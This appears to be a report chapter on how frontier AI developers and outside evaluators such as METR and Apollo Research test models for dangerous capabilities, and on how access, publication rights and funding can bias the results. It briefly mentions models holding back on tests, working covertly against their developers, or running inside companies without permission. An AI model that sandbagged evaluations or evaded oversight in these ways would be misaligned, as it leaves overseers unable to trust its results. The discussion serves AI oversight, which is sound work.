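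When a team tests its own model, the results can be biased even if nobody cheats. A team that gets an alarming score will probably look for a bug in the test, but it may not look as hard after a reassuring one. Over time, the team corrects the mistakes that make its model look dangerous and leaves those that make it look safe.

The choice of tasks alone can decide the result. Suppose a model can solve 12 of 40 hacking exercises. A developer that knows which 12 can make a ten-exercise test from the other 28, and the model will score zero. With ten exercises drawn at random from all 40, the model would score zero only about 1.5% of the time. Readers who see only the ten failures can't tell how the developer chose the exercises.

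Developers also have a reason to want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, where they compete with each other. A commenter on *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* suggests using this incentive by agreeing to treat any model above a certain score on such a benchmark as able to help with a weapon. A developer then couldn't make its model look harmless without also making it look mediocre. But a model trained narrowly for hacking could score badly on the benchmark and still be dangerous.

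### What there is to decide

An evaluator can be independent in some respects and not in others. A company might hire outsiders to run tests that its own staff designed, or let outsiders design everything but keep the right to stop them publishing. Bias can enter at each of these decisions:

| Decision | How it can make a model look safer than it is |
|---|---|
| Threats | Leave out the attackers whom the model would help most |
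| Tasks | Choose exercises that the model has already failed |
| Pass mark | Set it after seeing the scores, or out of reach of any current model |
| Elicitation | Stop improving the prompts, tools and budget while the score is low |
| Scoring | Dismiss successes as flukes, and count failures that the test caused |
| Publication | Withhold a worrying result, or the evidence that readers need to dispute a reassuring one |
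| Payment | Stop hiring evaluators who report dangers |

An honest evaluator can't make up for a bias that somebody else introduced earlier. If the developer overlooked a route to harm when designing the test, outsiders who run it perfectly will report an accurate score, but that score won't show whether the system could cause harm by that route.

Some of these decisions are much easier to check than others. If a developer publishes its pass mark before the test, anyone can compare the score with it afterwards. Checking the elicitation requires the model, the tools and plenty of time. Anthropic got less than half of METR's score from the same model on RE-Bench, and outsiders could see the gap only because METR had run the tasks too.

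### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and development. The model had done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule out that ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey in detail.

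The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which meant any probability below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent direct messages to employees whose answers implied more risk and asked them to clarify. It reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the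 five, though METR saw only summaries of the exchanges.

The survey's wording could also have encouraged low answers. Employees read in the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommends neutral wording, more participants and an option for probabilities below 1%. Its randomised trials with software developers also lead it to doubt that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

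METR also disputes the pass mark. Anthropic tried to rule out full automation of research, but METR argues that AI systems could speed up research enormously if they did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

Despite these problems, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Anthropic couldn't have used that last piece of evidence when deciding whether to release the model.

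### The score that would have changed the verdict

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that companies rarely say which result would have changed their conclusion. OpenAI gave its o3 model four biology tests. The model came close to the maximum score on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded, without explaining why, that o3 fell short of the company's threshold, though it thought its models were close. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro after reporting results from six multiple-choice tests, without comparing the scores to people's.

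OpenAI also said that its models didn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, though one of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them. Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI never said what percentage would have been sufficient.

A test result supports a developer's conclusion only to the extent that a different result would have changed that conclusion. If a developer would call its model incapable whatever the score, its procedure has a miss rate of 100%. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the model was capable should still think so after reading the developer's verdict.

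Stein-Perlman also found that Anthropic seemed to forget its own objection to a test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had stopped relying on the LAB-Bench biology questions because they were "saturated". Its report on the Claude 4 models didn't mention this and stated only that the models were below the threshold. Anthropic may have been relying on other tests by then, but it mostly didn't say which of its tests mattered.

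Anthropic also repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, a model in which it couldn't rule out dangerous biological capabilities. That comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacks such capabilities, because a less capable model could still have them.

By late 2026 developers had answered this criticism for some capabilities but not others. Anthropic has a measurable threshold for the acceleration of its own research, so thezvi could use the company's estimate to dispute its claim about Claude Mythos 5.2. On novel biological and chemical weapons, he still had the same complaint as Stein-Perlman.

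The companies' safety frameworks are often no more specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe", with no stated way to measure severity.

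Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Low scores are partly to be expected in such a young field, and Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promise, not what the companies do. But a promise only to "consider" a pause "as appropriate" is hard to break because it requires so little.

### What outsiders miss

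Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to understate what a model can do, but they often have less time, less access and less knowledge of the model. METR had only ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. An outside evaluator's failure to get a model to do something may therefore be weaker evidence that the model can't do it than the developer's own failure.

For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex software and answers to a questionnaire. This is more than an ordinary customer gets, but METR's list of what it received doesn't include fine-tuning, which the fourth step of the inability argument relies on to bring out hidden abilities. METR also relied partly on test scores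 from OpenAI, so its conclusions weren't wholly independent.

Bayes' rule shows when an outside test is worth more than an in-house one. Suppose again that a model has a 30% chance of being capable before testing, and that an in-house team with full access would miss 10% of capable models while outsiders would miss 40%. If both teams report honestly, a failure lowers the probability that the model is capable to about 4% on the in-house test and about 15% on the outside test.

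Now suppose that the in-house team explains away half of the passes by capable models. Its miss rate rises to 55%, and a failure lowers the probability that the model has the capability only to 19%. In this example, the in-house test remains better evidence than the outsiders' test as long as the team explains away fewer than a third of those passes. If both teams report a failure and their mistakes are independent, the probability falls to about 9%, which is lower than it would be after a failure on the outsiders' test alone.

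Nobody knows the real figures, but outsiders can improve their side of the comparison by using tests that developers play no part in. AISI built the network ranges on which it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, so neither developer could have chosen exercises its model was sure to fail. However, AISI's token limits still made failures in its early tests hard to interpret.

Alternatively, outsiders could choose the tasks and the developer could run them. The developer knows how to get the most from its model, and the outsiders don't need access to the weights. The outsiders could keep the tasks secret until the day of the test so that the developer can't prepare for specific ones.

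This arrangement still leaves the developer in control of the elicitation, so it could submit a poor scaffold or a small budget and truthfully report that the model failed. The outsiders would therefore need to read every transcript, as METR's guidelines recommend, and compare the set-up with the one the developer uses when it wants a high score. If the developer advertises a coding result obtained with 50 million tokens but tests for hacking with 2 million, it should have to explain the difference.

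Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information, but a developer that gives several small organisations access to its most capable model has to trust the security of each one.

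### Who may publish

Outsiders also have to be free to report alarming findings. The terms of METR's work with developers varied considerably during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. That investigation took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

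| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies | Their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and non-public data on monitoring and progress | Redact its own information or withdraw silently, but not approve the report |
| Review of Anthropic's February Risk Report | A non-public supplement and answers to questions | Redact sensitive information or veto the review (it did neither) |
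| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning and a questionnaire | Review and approve METR's post |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic | Benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers | Redact non-public information, though METR could say that it had |

METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would review METR's post only for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

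A veto or a silent exit does the most damage when a developer uses several evaluators. Suppose five teams independently test a model that has the capability, and each has a 40% chance of missing it. There is a 92% chance that at least one team reports that the model failed. If the developer lets only such reports appear, a reader who initially put the probability that the model has the capability at 30% should lower it only to about 28% after seeing one. Readers therefore need to know about every test that began, including unpublished ones.

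Developers can also redact the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions. In its study of research at Anthropic, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up their work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his admission that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

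Both of his reasons may be sound, but readers still have only the evaluator's word that the system is safe. That word is more credible from METR than from Anthropic, particularly since METR doesn't always agree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

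METR published that review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned. METR's review of the February report took more than seven weeks from the first documents to the final draft. A review this late can't inform the decision to release the model, though it can still correct the company's reasoning.

Evaluators may also soften their own reports. METR says its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected how it designed the pilot and which redactions it opposed. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although these might have helped readers decide which developer to trust. METR stands by its conclusions, and few organisations describe such pressures so openly.

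### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a developer's own staff may use a model long before that, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

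The main advantage of embedded evaluators for an inability argument is that they could watch the elicitation. They could see which scaffolds the company's researchers use when they want a model to succeed, and whether the team testing for dangerous capabilities uses the same ones. They could also find out about tests the company ran but didn't report.

Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a team from METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions,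 but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The CB-2 judgement is therefore in a field where the outside reviewer has the weakest publication rights. Anthropic says it will consider expanding those rights after the review.

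These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each team the internal resources it considers necessary for that team's assessment, not the general access an employee has.

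Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

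OpenAI's first assessments concern whether its models misbehave and whether its safeguards would catch them. They provide little direct evidence of what the models can do, but they could support one premise of an argument that a model lacks a capability, namely that it did not hold back on the test. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to work covertly against their developers' intentions, and a model that does so might also hold back on a test.

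Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If employees are afraid to mention an unreported test, evaluators will have trouble learning about it.

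### Who pays

Evaluators who rely on a developer for income have a reason to please it. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free tokens and access to their models. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing a developer's goodwill would harm it less than it would harm a small firm.

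An evaluator can depend on a developer for access even if the developer doesn't pay it. Of the 15 model evaluations on METR's list, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test their released models as a customer, but it would lose access to the models' raw reasoning and to any versions that don't refuse requests.

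Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also pays directly for the work of Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter from a group of evaluators, which argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it would still have a reason to protect the partnership.

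OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, raises a similar doubt. The main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but it doesn't give the public an independent assessment.

Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators to companies. Evaluators would not lose income by reporting a danger, and developers could not choose lenient evaluators. The fund would need rules on how much access each company must give evaluators, since a company could otherwise pay its share and give them very little to examine.

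### What the rules require

In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord doesn't settle what those evaluators may do, and Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over what evaluators can see, investigate and publish.

The laws that Stelling and colleagues describe focus on the companies' own frameworks. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

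Fining companies for breaking their own rules can encourage them to write vague ones. A developer that commits to a pass mark of 10% on a named set of exercises takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" testing. A law could counter this by specifying what a framework must contain, including the test result that would change the developer's verdict.

Few of the 12 frameworks provide for strong internal checks either. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. If nobody at a company is responsible for challenging a reassuring test result, outside evaluators may be the first to do so.

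### Putting the system on trial

Clymer and colleagues propose that a red team from outside the company write a "risk case", which sets out how the system could cause a catastrophe. Regulators would read it alongside the developer's safety case. The outside team would be separate from the red team that designs the developer's proxy tasks.

The idea comes from aviation. After the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, Charles Haddon-Cave criticised its safety case and proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases, so that evaluators would focus on finding possible failures. Clymer and colleagues also cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who observed that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that assessors may not notice the omissions.

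Ideally, the two sides would exchange several rounds of arguments and meet in person. Clymer and colleagues compare this to the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, in which outside experts discuss a product, the public can often take part, and the members vote. Regulators could pay for skilled red teams so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

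In the power grid example, the developer would present its model's failure on the hacking exercises. The opposing team could undermine this argument without showing that the model could cause a blackout. It could find a scaffold that lets the model solve the exercises, or a route into the network that doesn't require the skills they test. It could also show that the evaluators stopped a run while the score was still rising.

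If this team tries all of these and fails, its failure is better evidence than the developer's, because the team would have gained from success. This is true only if the team has enough access and time. A team that gets two weeks and no fine-tuning could fail for the same reasons as any other outsider, and the developer might then cite that failure as evidence that the system lacks the capability.

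A red team that gains from finding dangers will have its own bias. It might count a success that depended on help no real attacker could provide, or call an exercise realistic when the simulated network had no defenders. The developer can point this out in its reply, but somebody has to decide who is right. Regulators would need enough expertise to follow a dispute about scaffolds and token budgets. Part of the hearing would also have to be private, since a convincing risk case might contain instructions for an attack.

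METR's review of the February Risk Report worked partly in this way. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, then dropped two objections from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. But METR was assessing the company's argument, not building the strongest case against it, and no third party had the power to decide between them. Clymer and colleagues would give that power to a regulator or an industry committee. They would also have auditors keep checking the safety case after release and revoke the system's certification if new evidence invalidated the case.
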